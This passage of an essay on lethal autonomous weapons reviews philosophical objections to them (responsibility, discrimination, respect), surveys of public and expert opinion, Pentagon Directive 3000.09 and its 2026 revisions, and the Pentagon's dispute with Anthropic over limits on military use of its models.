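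Simpson and Müller's comparison assumes the war will happen with or without robots. If a government attacks only because none of its own soldiers will die, the civilians would have had peace without robots, and *r*<sub>1</sub> is the wrong baseline. They called this objection serious and left it open. Sparrow made a related point in *Robots and Respect* about people who say they would rather face robots than badly trained nineteen-year-old soldiers. These people are choosing between two threats from the same army, so their preference does not make the attack right. Still, an army that is going to attack anyway should use whichever means puts civilians in less danger.

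Not all of Sparrow's premises withstand this argument. Simpson and Müller did not dispute that present machines cannot be responsible, and nobody knows how to punish a machine. Programmers have a good defence if they tested their work and disclosed its faults, but not if they were careless. The premise about commanders is the weakest, because commanders are responsible for choosing to use an unpredictable weapon. It may be unfair to put all the blame on a junior officer who was ordered to use it, but then the blame belongs higher up the chain of command.

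The requirement that someone be answerable is too strict if it means that someone must be to blame for every death, since even a careful army kills people by accident. But it is reasonable to require someone to answer for the decision to use the weapon and explain the deaths it caused, and an army could meet that requirement with most of the autonomous weapons that engineers are likely to build soon. The argument therefore supports records and a clear chain of command better than it supports a ban. Sparrow himself had moved in this direction by 2016, when he suspected that his argument needed a more demanding idea of autonomy and thought some of the weapons then in development would have no agency at all.

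### Telling civilians from fighters

Sharkey's main objection, in *Killing Made Easy*, is that robots cannot reliably tell whom they may lawfully attack. This objection does not depend on a theory of responsibility. A programmer can write "if civilian, do not shoot", but the instruction is useless unless the computer has a precise definition of a civilian, and the laws of war do not supply one. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant, and requires armies to treat doubtful cases as civilians.

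Even with a definition, the robot would need evidence to apply it. Sharkey thought its cameras, lasers and heat sensors might distinguish a person from a car but do little else. Software that recognised faces in a laboratory worked badly on people who were moving, and British teenagers could defeat surveillance cameras by wearing hoods. Against insurgents without uniforms, a robot would have to work out what people intended. Sharkey's examples were insurgents burying their dead and children forced to carry empty rifles. A robot that looked for weapons would find them in both scenes, while a soldier might understand what was happening.

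Sharkey compared future robots to the BLU-108, an American weapon that comes down by parachute and releases four warheads, which target hot objects of a certain height. This works well over a column of tanks, but in a town the warheads would destroy buses and cars. A person has to aim the weapon at the right place, and it can only reach targets within about 820 feet. A mobile robot that was no better at recognising targets could travel until it ran out of fuel. Sharkey also doubted that Canning's robots could recognise weapons, and pictured one killing a little girl who pointed her ice cream at it to offer it some.

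The lack of a definition matters less now, because image-recognition software learns to identify a bus from labelled examples, without a written description. But people have to label those examples, and they could not tell from a photograph of Asaro's Afghan householder with his gun which label was right.

AI models also still have difficulty with vision. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 general AI models on 544 questions that people find easy. One question showed a picture of coffee mugs and asked how many of those in front had no steam rising. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8 per cent on a measure of how often they succeeded consistently across groups of four similar questions and across repeated attempts. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers,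 and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses when models were given 2,876 visual tasks that are easy for people.

These results partly support Sharkey, who had said reliability was the key issue when lives were at stake. A weapon that usually recognises a school bus may still be unacceptable if it fails when the bus turns a corner. But the tests are only indirect evidence about weapons. A general model must answer questions about pictures of almost anything, whereas a weapon's software may need to recognise only a few kinds of vehicle, often by radar or heat. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions on which a failure would be surprising, so the error rates they report are a poor guide to performance on ordinary images.

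In other ways, their test was easier than war. Nobody was trying to fool the models with camouflage, and counting coffee mugs does not require understanding what people intend. To test Sharkey's objection directly, researchers would have to run a weapon's own software on sensor data from realistic battles and give soldiers the same task.

### What Sparrow conceded

Sparrow agreed with Sharkey about cities and wars against insurgents, but argued in *Robots and Respect* that critics had overlooked easier settings. Besides submarine warfare, he pointed to tanks, warships and combat aircraft, which usually look different from civilian vehicles on radar or infrared. Recognition systems could already tell them apart reliably. If an army confined its robots to a marked area where any military object was worth destroying, the robots might even make fewer mistakes than people. Sparrow concluded that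 some opponents were wrong to call autonomous weapons inherently indiscriminate.

He still saw a serious problem in recognizing enemies who can no longer fight. A warship with a hole below the waterline, whose whole crew is busy keeping it afloat, may look the same on radar as one that is about to fire. A wounded soldier on the ground can look like one lying in ambush. Armies might agree on a "surrender beacon", but an unconscious soldier cannot switch one on.

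Some engineers had suggested that a robot should ask a person whenever it met a difficult case. Sparrow replied that recognising a difficult ethical question takes as much judgment as answering it. This is not always true, because a robot could ask for help whenever anyone came within a certain distance, without understanding why that mattered. But it would probably ask too often, and it would need a radio link that the enemy might jam.

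Sparrow also rejected Arkin's standard of doing better than human soldiers. A soldier who carelessly kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse himself by saying that others kill three. That is right about careless or deliberate killing, but it is less clear that the same standard should apply to mistakes that remain after every reasonable precaution. Sparrow thought that using a machine known to make such mistakes was itself wrong, unless only the number of deaths matters. But armies also send out young soldiers knowing that some of them will shoot the wrong person.

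### Respect for the enemy

To oppose robots even in places where they might be accurate enough, Sparrow drew on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued in 1972 that people must treat their enemies as persons even while trying to kill them. On this view, a soldier who checks whether someone is a combatant recognises that the person might have had a right not to be attacked. If a robot makes the choice, no human decides whether that particular person should live or die.

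Sparrow saw a difficulty with this. A robot is not a moral agent, so it may make more sense to say that the officer who launches it does the killing. The officer doesn't know who will die, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates or lays a mine. If those officers can show their enemies enough respect, the officer who launches the robot can too.

Sparrow therefore relied on convention. Mutilating a corpse causes the dead person no pain, but it is a war crime because people understand it as contempt for a human being. He thought that public hostility to killer robots expressed a similar understanding. He considered this a sufficient basis for a treaty, but admitted it made the case much weaker than opponents of the weapons might like.

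Simpson and Müller replied that conventions change. Shoppers were reluctant to use self-service checkouts but soon got used to them, and hardly anyone now thinks artillery is a disrespectful way to kill. But attitudes can also harden, and Sparrow pointed out that many people had accepted chemical weapons before the world condemned them. A ban might itself sustain the revulsion, which gives campaigners a reason to hurry but also means the argument could weaken if they fail.

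The argument also seems weakest where Sparrow most needed it. People may well be horrified by a robot that hunts a man through a street, but there has been little outcry over mines that sink submarines by themselves. Sparrow tried to exclude simple automatic weapons by defining an autonomous weapon as one complex enough to leave some doubt about what it will attack, but it is hard to see why killing sailors with a simpler torpedo would be more respectful.

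### One ban, different aims

People who want to protect civilians, preserve human dignity or prevent an arms race can all support a ban, but they would not all accept the same alternative. If the aim is to protect civilians, a machine that recognised them better than soldiers do would be a reason to relax the ban. Gubrud saw this problem in *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, a personal essay on ICRAC's website, where he wrote that worries about distinguishing civilians from combatants supported regulation and a slow approach, not a ban. He therefore wanted human control to be a new principle that campaigners would not have to derive from the existing laws of war.

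If the aim of a ban is to protect human dignity, better accuracy does not weaken the case for it. Asaro had already said that even if a machine could recognise soldiers as well as a human does, that would not justify letting it kill them. A treaty with this aim could concentrate on weapons that kill people and exempt missile defences.

Altmann and Gubrud were most concerned about an arms race. They thought greater accuracy could make it worse, because rivals have the most reason to copy weapons that work. In *Stopping killer robots*, Gubrud (2014) expected that the major powers would not seriously consider a ban without substantial pressure from civil society. He also feared an accidental war. In several Cold War emergencies, one person or a few people chose not to escalate. Two hostile networks of autonomous weapons, each designed in secret, might react to each other in ways neither side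 expected, and fighting could start before anyone recognized a false alarm.

Nobody has evidence of how such networks would behave in a crisis, and people can also start shooting because of a false alarm, as happened on the *Vincennes*. But a person in control at least has a chance to stop. This argument applies to weapons that attack ships and tanks far from civilians. The risk of an arms race also helps explain why the Berlin signatories wanted to limit the number and range of remotely controlled robots, even though human operators make any decision to kill.

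Human Rights Watch (2015) noted that many AI researchers shared these concerns about security. One of them was Stuart Russell, whom the group had asked in 2013 to support the campaign. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he called the emphasis on accidental killings "a strategic mistake". He was more afraid of drones smaller than a tin of shoe polish, each carrying three grams of explosive. A shipping container might hold a million of them, and a few people could release them all at once to kill every man in a city or every member of an ethnic group. These drones would be more dangerous if they were good at telling people apart, so solving the problem Sharkey described would not make them safe.

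In late 2019 Russell joined a small group of supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to look for a compromise. They considered banning only weapons below a certain weight and explosive charge. This would rule out swarms of tiny drones but let countries keep developing autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. Russell thought it would be better than nothing, although it would in effect accept that machines may decide whom to kill. Asaro had rejected that principle, and Gubrud expected the large weapons that the compromise would allow to help drive an arms race.

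## A survey of roboticists, soldiers, policymakers and the public

Arkin, Canning and the founders of ICRAC each argued for a position, but their articles did not show how many roboticists or soldiers shared it. In 2007, Arkin and Lilia Moshkina, who worked in his laboratory at Georgia Tech, surveyed several hundred people online. *Lethality and Autonomous Systems* reported the answers of 430 of them.

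In *Lethality and autonomous robots*, Arkin (2007) presented the survey and the work on the ethical governor as parts of one Army-funded study, so he had a stake in the answers. Moshkina and Arkin wrote that they hoped to "understand, define, and shape expectations" about battlefield robots, and shaping expectations is not a neutral aim. But the results did not suit them, since most respondents objected to letting an autonomous robot kill.

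### Who answered

Moshkina and Arkin could not afford to contact a random sample, so they advertised for participants. They reached roboticists through a professional society's newsletter and magazine, and through handouts at two conferences and a robot football tournament. They sought other participants in online discussion groups, through articles in The Economist and Der Spiegel, among Georgia Tech's army cadets and at Arkin's own talks. Most people had to ask for a link to the questionnaire, and 504 of the 618 who received one responded. They also wrote to 268 politicians in Georgia and Oregon, of whom 13 responded.

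The survey grouped respondents by the experience they reported. Of the 430 whose answers were complete enough to use, 234 had done robotics research, 127 had military experience and 69 had made policy. The 116 with none of this experience counted as the general public. The first three groups overlap, and 27 per cent of the roboticists also had military experience and 16 per cent had made policy.

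The "public" in this survey consists of people who heard about a study of lethal robots and asked to take part. Of all respondents, 89 per cent were men, about two-thirds were between 21 and 40, and 86 per cent had a positive attitude towards robots. Moshkina and Arkin acknowledged that the sample was not representative. They ran statistical tests only on the roboticists, whom they thought they had covered best, although the roboticists were also volunteers.

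Another 87 people started the survey but gave no usable answers. The largest group, 43 per cent, stopped when the questions turned to the jobs that soldiers and robots might do in war. Moshkina and Arkin suspected the subject made them uncomfortable. If so, the published figures somewhat overstate how acceptable people found these robots.

### A soldier, a controlled robot and an autonomous one

The survey compared a human soldier and two kinds of robot. One robot served as an "extension" of a soldier, who controlled what it did. The other was autonomous and made its own decisions, including decisions to use lethal force. Respondents answered the same questions about all three, and a random half took them in reverse order.

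One set of questions concerned six roles, such as sentry duty and direct combat. Averaged over the roles, 85 per cent of respondents accepted the soldier, 73 per cent the controlled robot and 51 per cent the autonomous robot. Acceptance of the autonomous robot varied widely by role. It was 85 per cent in reconnaissance and 73 per cent in sentry duty, but only 40 per cent in direct combat and 30 per cent in crowd control. Moshkina and Arkin thought people were wary of robots that might use force around civilians.

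The other set of questions was about taking human life in open war and in covert operations, both at home and abroad. The table shows the share of each group that agreed taking life was acceptable, averaged over the four situations.

| Group | Human soldier | Controlled robot | Autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roboticists | 65% | 54% | 31% |
| Military experience | 79% | 70% | 44% |
| Policymaking experience | 81% | 71% | 45% |
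| General public | 64% | 49% | 25% |
| All respondents | 68% | 56% | 33% |

People with military or policymaking experience were more willing to accept killing by an autonomous robot, but also more willing to accept killing by a soldier. In every group, acceptance was 34 to 39 percentage points lower for the autonomous robot than for the soldier. Much of the difference between the groups may therefore reflect attitudes to killing in war rather than to robots. Proportionally, though, acceptance fell most among the public, by about three-fifths, compared with a little over two-fifths among people with military experience. These comparisons are rough, since even a random sample of 69 policymakers would have a margin of error of about twelve percentage points.

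The roboticists disagreed with one another. On a scale from one (strongly agree) to five (strongly disagree), those raised in the United States averaged 2.4 on the questions about taking life, and those raised elsewhere averaged 3.3. Roboticists with and without much experience of firearms differed by the same amount. Both gaps appeared in answers about human soldiers as well as robots, so they reflect attitudes to force in general.

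Overall, 56 per cent of respondents disagreed with letting an autonomous robot take human life, including 36 per cent who disagreed strongly. Moshkina and Arkin had asked them to assume that the robots followed the same laws of war as soldiers. Those who disagreed despite accepting that assumption must have had a different objection from Sharkey's main one, that robots would break the law. Their reasons may have been closer to Asaro's or to the arguments from dignity. But some respondents may not have accepted the assumption, and two-thirds also said they were worried about civilians.

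### Standards, orders and blame

Two-thirds of respondents wanted to hold robots to higher ethical standards than soldiers, and only 2 per cent wanted lower ones. Support for higher standards was highest among the public, at 70 per cent, and lowest among people with military experience, at 58 per cent.

When asked whether a robot should be able to refuse an unethical order from a human, 59 per cent of respondents agreed and 25 per cent disagreed. Policymakers were the most reluctant, with 49 per cent in favour. Moshkina and Arkin concluded that people might care more about a robot behaving ethically than about it staying under human control. That conclusion goes too far, because a robot that can refuse to fire adds a second veto without removing the human's. Someone can want robots to refuse unethical orders and also want a person to approve every attack.

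The questions about blame are relevant to the responsibility gap. If a controlled robot killed someone by mistake, 89 per cent of respondents would hold the soldier controlling it significantly responsible, and about 40 per cent would blame the designer. For an autonomous robot, which has no controlling soldier, respondents put most of the responsibility on senior military authorities (77 per cent) and the designer (71 per cent), followed by politicians (58 per cent). The robot itself came last, at 41 per cent, and an equal share said it was not responsible at all.

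Respondents readily found people to blame, but Sparrow asked whether blaming them would be fair. The list of possible culprits left out the hardest case, a junior officer ordered to use the robot.

Respondents then rated the same six matters twice, as possible benefits of using lethal robots and as possible dangers.

| Matter | Significant benefit | Significant danger |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers' lives | 79% | 46% |
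| Soldiers' psychological trauma | 62% | 17% |
| Civilians' lives | 53% | 67% |
| Cost | 45% | 21% |
| Results in battle | 43% | 29% |
| Friendly fire | 38% | 37% |

Civilian lives, which Arkin most hoped to protect, were the only issue on which clearly more people saw a danger than a benefit. Some evidently saw both, since the percentages for danger and benefit add up to more than 100. Sixty-nine per cent also thought robots would make wars easier to start. That worry was most common among the public, at 74 per cent, but more than 60 per cent of the military and policymaking groups shared it.

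Three-quarters of respondents agreed with Arkin that anger would not help a military robot. But 59 per cent thought sympathy would help, and 49 per cent thought guilt would. Many respondents apparently wanted the compassion that Sharkey said robots would lack.

### Nine countries in 2026

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), a later and much larger study, tested whether unease about autonomous killing extends to military AI in general. It surveyed 1,000 internet users in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The polling company Ipsos used quotas so that each sample matched the country's online population by age, sex and region. The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, so they could not choose them to fit the results.

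Respondents rated six military uses of AI from one (not at all appropriate) to seven (completely appropriate). Three of the uses, such as finding enemy supply routes in satellite images, did not involve killing. The other three were choosing possible targets for air strikes, suggesting attacks during combat, and operating a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

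The automatic defence system was the least popular use in every country, which agrees with Moshkina and Arkin's findings, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. British respondents rated the satellite analysis 5.08.

Jungherr and colleagues measured principled opposition separately, by asking whether people agreed with three statements:

- Machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control.
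- Autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms.
- Using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable.

Agreement with the first statement was strong, averaging 6.17 out of seven in Germany, but Germans still gave the automatic defence system 4.15. People can evidently endorse a rule and still tolerate a weapon that breaks it. The word "defence" may have raised the system's rating, and some respondents may have pictured a system that shoots down missiles. Many were also unsure, and about a third of the French respondents gave the automatic system no rating.

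Jungherr and colleagues then estimated how well each attitude predicted support for the six uses together, holding the other attitudes constant. The best predictor was a belief that AI benefits society. Each extra point on that scale went with 0.45 points more support. An extra point of hawkishness (willingness to use military force) went with 0.17 points more. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy made almost no difference. It did make a difference for the automatic defence system alone, but its effect there was about a quarter as large as that of believing in AI's benefits.

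The role of hawkishness fits the pattern in the 2007 survey, where the groups that accepted more killing by robots also accepted more killing by soldiers. Nationality explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in support. To the researchers' surprise, people who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. They may have thought their own country could not do without such a dangerous technology, but a survey taken at a single time cannot test that explanation.

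The mild ratings in this study contrast with the polls that campaigners usually cite. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) describes a 2018 poll, commissioned by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, in which 61 per cent of people across 28 countries opposed using fully autonomous weapons. In another poll a year later, 73 per cent of respondents in ten EU countries wanted their governments to work for a ban. These polls asked about a category of weapon, whereas Jungherr and colleagues described one weapon doing one job against enemy units. Wording can also blur what people object to. In a US poll for the advocacy group ARI (2026), 66 per cent wanted military safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, but one question covered both, so it is unclear how many cared mainly about the weapons.

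### Would a better weapon change their minds?

Arkin's case depends on robots that perform better than soldiers, so it matters whether better performance would win people over. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of opinion research, describes an American experiment from 2015 that tested how support for autonomous weapons changed with their description. Support was 61 per cent among people told that the weapons would protect US soldiers and were more effective than the alternatives, and 41 per cent among those told that the weapons were offensive and no more effective.

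The two descriptions differ in both purpose and effectiveness, so this comparison cannot show which difference mattered more. Effectiveness is also not the same as accuracy, since a bomb that reliably destroys a convoy is effective even if it kills everyone in the taxi beside it. To test Arkin's argument directly, researchers would tell some respondents that the robot kills fewer civilians than soldiers do and others that it kills as many, keeping everything else the same.

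Still, a gap of 20 points means many people's views depend on what they expect the weapon to do. Almost two-fifths withheld their support even under the favourable description. Jungherr and colleagues cite work by the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Sarah Maxey that helps explain this. Some opponents object morally to removing humans from decisions about life and death, while others object because of the results they expect. Asaro is in the first group and Altmann is partly in the second.

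Findings from other studies differ on how much autonomy itself matters. In a 2015 poll by the Open Roboethics Institute, also described in the review, 71 per cent of respondents preferred their country to fight with remotely operated rather than autonomous weapons. In a 2024 study in Japan, people cared more about protecting civilians than about protecting soldiers but had no significant preference between the two kinds of weapon.

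Rivals' behaviour can also affect public support. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reported a Gallup poll of 3,128 Americans in which 39 per cent supported developing AI-enabled weapons and 48 per cent opposed it. Support rose to 53 per cent if another country was building them. This reason for supporting the weapons does not depend on how well they behave, and Altmann and Gubrud feared that such a reaction would drive an arms race.

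### Engineers and officials

Surveys of people who build AI mostly ask whether they would work for the military, not how much autonomy a weapon should have. When Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) asked American AI professionals about working on Pentagon projects, 38 per cent were positive, 39 per cent neutral and 24 per cent negative. CSET sent the questionnaire to several thousand people, but only 160 took part, according to Axios' *AI talent appears open to working on defense* (2020).

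About 40 per cent of the professionals said they would be more willing to work on a project if it were defensive, according to CSET's *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* Those who knew the Pentagon better, or had worked for one of its contractors, were also more positive. Familiarity may have reassured them, or people with doubts may have avoided such employers.

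Researchers who publish at leading machine-learning conferences have been much more hostile to weapons work. In one survey of 524 such researchers, respondents overwhelmingly opposed colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons but objected less to other military uses, particularly logistics.

For *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence*, the research organisation RAND surveyed 1,178 people between December 2020 and April 2021 to compare software engineers at defence contractors, in Silicon Valley and in leading computer science departments. Two Defense Department offices paid for the work, according to the project's data plan, *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide*. At least a third of participants at three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI, according to the trade news site Executive Gov (2022). Yet nearly 90 per cent of all participants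 thought military force would be justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies, so most of the uncomfortable engineers were probably not pacifists.

People who work on national security have doubts about lethal autonomy too. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 American practitioners, 87 per cent of whom had worked for the government. Fifty-six per cent wanted a red line against lethal autonomy without human authorisation, 61 per cent wanted the United States to pursue arms control for AI-enabled weapons, and 96 per cent wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, supported the survey, and the respondents were not a random sample.

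A person's profession only loosely predicts their position on autonomous killing. In 2007, people with military and policymaking experience were more accepting of it than roboticists, but most of them did not accept it either. Roboticists' answers varied with where they grew up and whether they had handled guns. Arkin and Sharkey, both roboticists, reached opposite conclusions.

The surveys show even less about what people want autonomy for. Someone who accepts a robot sentry may hope to save soldiers, civilians or money. Moshkina and Arkin asked whether people expected each of these effects, but not whether the effects were their reasons for accepting the robot. Nor did they report whether people who expected fewer civilian deaths were more likely to accept it. People with military experience were more accepting of autonomous robots than the public, and more of them expected robots to save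 civilians (61 per cent, against 50 per cent of the public). Perhaps that expectation persuaded them, or perhaps they already favoured the robots and so expected good effects from them. A researcher could test this by asking the same people whether they would still accept the robot if it saved soldiers but killed more civilians.

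## The Pentagon's autonomy policy and its push for more

American military planners wanted more autonomy largely for practical reasons, including staffing. A Predator needs a pilot and a sensor operator on the ground, as well as people to maintain it and watch its video. In 2009 the US Air Force published a plan for its unmanned aircraft up to 2047, in which one pilot would control several aircraft, much as Canning wanted for the Navy. The planners expected people to move from "in the loop" to "on the loop" as AI improved, and aircraft eventually to make combat decisions without human input. They added that political and military leaders would first have to settle the legal and ethical questions.

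The planners also thought computers would eventually make decisions far faster than pilots could. Like Arkin, they worried about jammed radio links, which both sides later faced in Ukraine. They feared falling behind as well. In 2016 the Defense Science Board urged the Pentagon to adopt autonomy faster, partly to stay ahead of adversaries who would use it too.

These reasons do not all justify the same kind of machine. To save staff, a drone mainly has to fly, navigate and search by itself, and one operator could still approve attacks by ten drones if they seldom attacked at the same time. The need for speed is a reason to let a machine fire by itself, but chiefly at incoming missiles, and armed forces had already allowed that for decades. Losing the link to the operator is a stronger reason to automate attacks on other targets, because the drone may otherwise be unable to attack. Fear of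 rivals sets no clear limit, since it can justify building whatever the other side might build.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, on 21 November 2012, the same week that Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*. It reissued the policy in January 2023. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, describes the new version in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* as the first major update.

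The Department of Defense's revised *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines autonomous weapons in the usual way, as weapons that can select and attack targets without an operator. The definition covers both weapons with a human on the loop and unsupervised ones.

A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or particular groups of targets that an operator has selected. If an officer picks out one formation of enemy tanks and a missile chooses among them, the missile is semi-autonomous. It would be autonomous if the officer sent it to attack any tank of a certain model.

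The classification can depend on how soldiers use a weapon as well as on its design. Missiles that find their target only after launch still count as semi-autonomous if the crew follows procedures that make it likely that only the chosen target will be in view when the sensor switches on. In a more crowded place, the same missile might hit something that nobody had selected.

The directive's central requirement is that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase its long glossary doesn't define. A commander might exercise judgment by approving each shot, or by sending a robot into an empty stretch of sea for six hours with orders to sink submarines. American diplomats have defended the phrase at the UN, where campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", which would require a person to understand and control each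 use of force well enough to be accountable for it.

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The third official is the research chief before development and the head of acquisition before fielding. The table shows how the rules apply to some examples.

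| Weapon | Does it need the senior review? |
|---|---|
| Homing missile fired at a ship that an operator chose | No, because it is semi-autonomous |
| Supervised gun that shoots down missiles attacking a ship or base | No |
| Supervised weapon that protects a drone or robot boat from enemy drones | No |
| Device that jams enemy equipment by itself without physical force | No |
| Robot that searches an area for any tank of a certain model | Yes |
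| Robot that selects and attacks people | Yes |
| Mine or cyberweapon | No, because the directive does not cover it |

Before development, the officials check that the weapon's design allows enough human judgment and accounts for the danger to anyone who is not a target. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or get more instructions from an operator. Before fielding, they check for realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, trained operators, a legal weapons review and a plan for monitoring the weapon in service. Engineers must also have shown that they can reprogram it quickly if it doesn't work as intended. A substantial change to its software, targets or surroundings requires a new review.

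Under the directive's definition of failure, engineers have to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", rather than eliminate them, while still achieving the mission. Simpson and Müller wanted a similar standard when they compared robots to bridges, but the Pentagon has not set a figure for what is acceptable.

The directive does not ban any kind of weapon. Navy lawyers told Canning that they would probably not approve a robot that attacked people on its own, but the directive contains no such rule. The United States could field a robot that chose and killed people without supervision if the required officials approved it and it could be used lawfully. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

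### Changes in 2026

In April 2026 the Joint Staff revised its doctrine on how American forces choose targets but did not publish it. Bloomberg obtained the text, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carried Bloomberg's account. A new chapter describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones in which AI initiates them and a human monitors. It also warns that faster warfare and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Planners had given both reasons, among others, years earlier.

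The doctrine acknowledged serious moral and legal dilemmas and called for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but did not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That can be true of current AI without contradicting a forecast about future systems. The official's claim presumably excludes older automatic weapons such as Phalanx and Patriot.

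On 5 June President Donald Trump ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days, until early September, to issue it and required a review every year after that. The new version had to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command. The memorandum contains no instruction to keep or drop the phrase about human judgment.

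The Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version by early December. It may have missed the deadline or revised the policy privately, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The 2023 directive is therefore the latest version outsiders can examine, but they can't be certain it is still in force.

Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, said he could imagine AI determining which targets to hit, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). But he said people would need confidence that it would deliver violence only where they intended. A more reliable machine could meet that condition, though it would not satisfy Asaro, whose objection did not depend on accuracy.

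### From Replicator to a new command

Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defense secretary who had approved the 2023 directive, announced a programme called Replicator that August. It was supposed to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops by fielding, within two years, thousands of autonomous systems cheap enough for commanders to accept losing many of them. A second phase, in 2024, focused on defending bases against small drones. By the August 2025 deadline, the Pentagon had reportedly fielded hundreds of systems instead of thousands. It moved the work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command.

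On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, alongside such commands as those for Europe and the Pacific, according to Peniston (2026) in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*. It would have some of the powers of a separate service, such as the Army or Navy, so that it could speed up the adoption of robots everywhere.

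A team called Project Agincourt is setting it up. Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, set out a timetable in a memo of 30 November that Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported:

- By 4 December 2026, they were to tell the services to create careers in robotics.
- By 31 December, they are to discuss the command's powers with Congress.
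- By 7 January 2027, the Pentagon is to send Trump its choice of commander.
- By 1 October 2027, the command is to begin operating.

Congress must authorise a new combatant command. West and Strasiser wrote that Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if lawmakers do not act in time.

The command's name suggests a greater role for machine decisions than its mission does. West and Strasiser described the mission as building affordable unmanned equipment in quantity and "winning the cost exchange", roughly making the enemy spend more than the United States does. A remotely controlled drone would serve that purpose if it were cheap enough. In an earlier letter, quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, they promised to use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems to buy in bulk. It matters a great deal whether those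 tests will count wrongly chosen targets as well as destroyed ones, but the quoted passages do not make this clear.

Large numbers of drones nevertheless create pressure for autonomy. Canning's complaint about needing one operator per robot becomes more serious when an army has tens of thousands of robots. Planners have long hoped to have one person supervise many robots, and at that scale they need to.

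The Pentagon has also been shortening approvals. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo on counter-drone weapons that Hegseth signed on 28 September. Under the memo, lawyers should finish reviewing such a weapon within ten days of receiving the necessary information, and commanders should weigh the danger of delay alongside the danger of using the weapon. This is reasonable when enemy drones are attacking a base. But the directive requires no senior review for many of these weapons if a person supervises them, so the legal review is one of the few independent checks on them.

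### Anthropic's two limits

The Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic disagreed over who may set limits on military AI. American forces had used Anthropic's Claude models on classified systems, and reportedly in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The two sides were negotiating a $200 million deal to develop prototypes. The Pentagon wanted access for "all lawful uses", as BusinessToday's *DC appeals court Pentagon blacklist against AI startup Anthropic. What it means?* explained. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

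Anthropic opposed domestic surveillance because it violated fundamental rights, and autonomous weapons because AI was not yet reliable enough, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The second reason resembles Altmann's argument from the weakness of AI, and it would no longer apply if the models became reliable enough. Anthropic's position was still stricter than Directive 3000.09, under which a fully autonomous weapon can be lawful and approved.

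Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to dictate military policy. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, complained that the company's terms ruled out managing battles and developing weapons, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That restriction is much broader than the two limits Anthropic describes. The full terms would show which account is more accurate, but either way, the Pentagon wanted to decide for itself which lawful uses were wise.

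There is a good argument for the Pentagon's position. Voters can remove a government but not a software company, and soldiers who rely on a model need to know that it will work during an operation. Trump's June memorandum made this policy by ordering agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system they depend on. But a company that openly refuses to sell its product for a use it considers unsafe is not deceiving anyone, and the Pentagon could have bought a different model.

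When Anthropic held to its limits, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude. In March Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, a step the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, and the courts ruled differently on the two designations.

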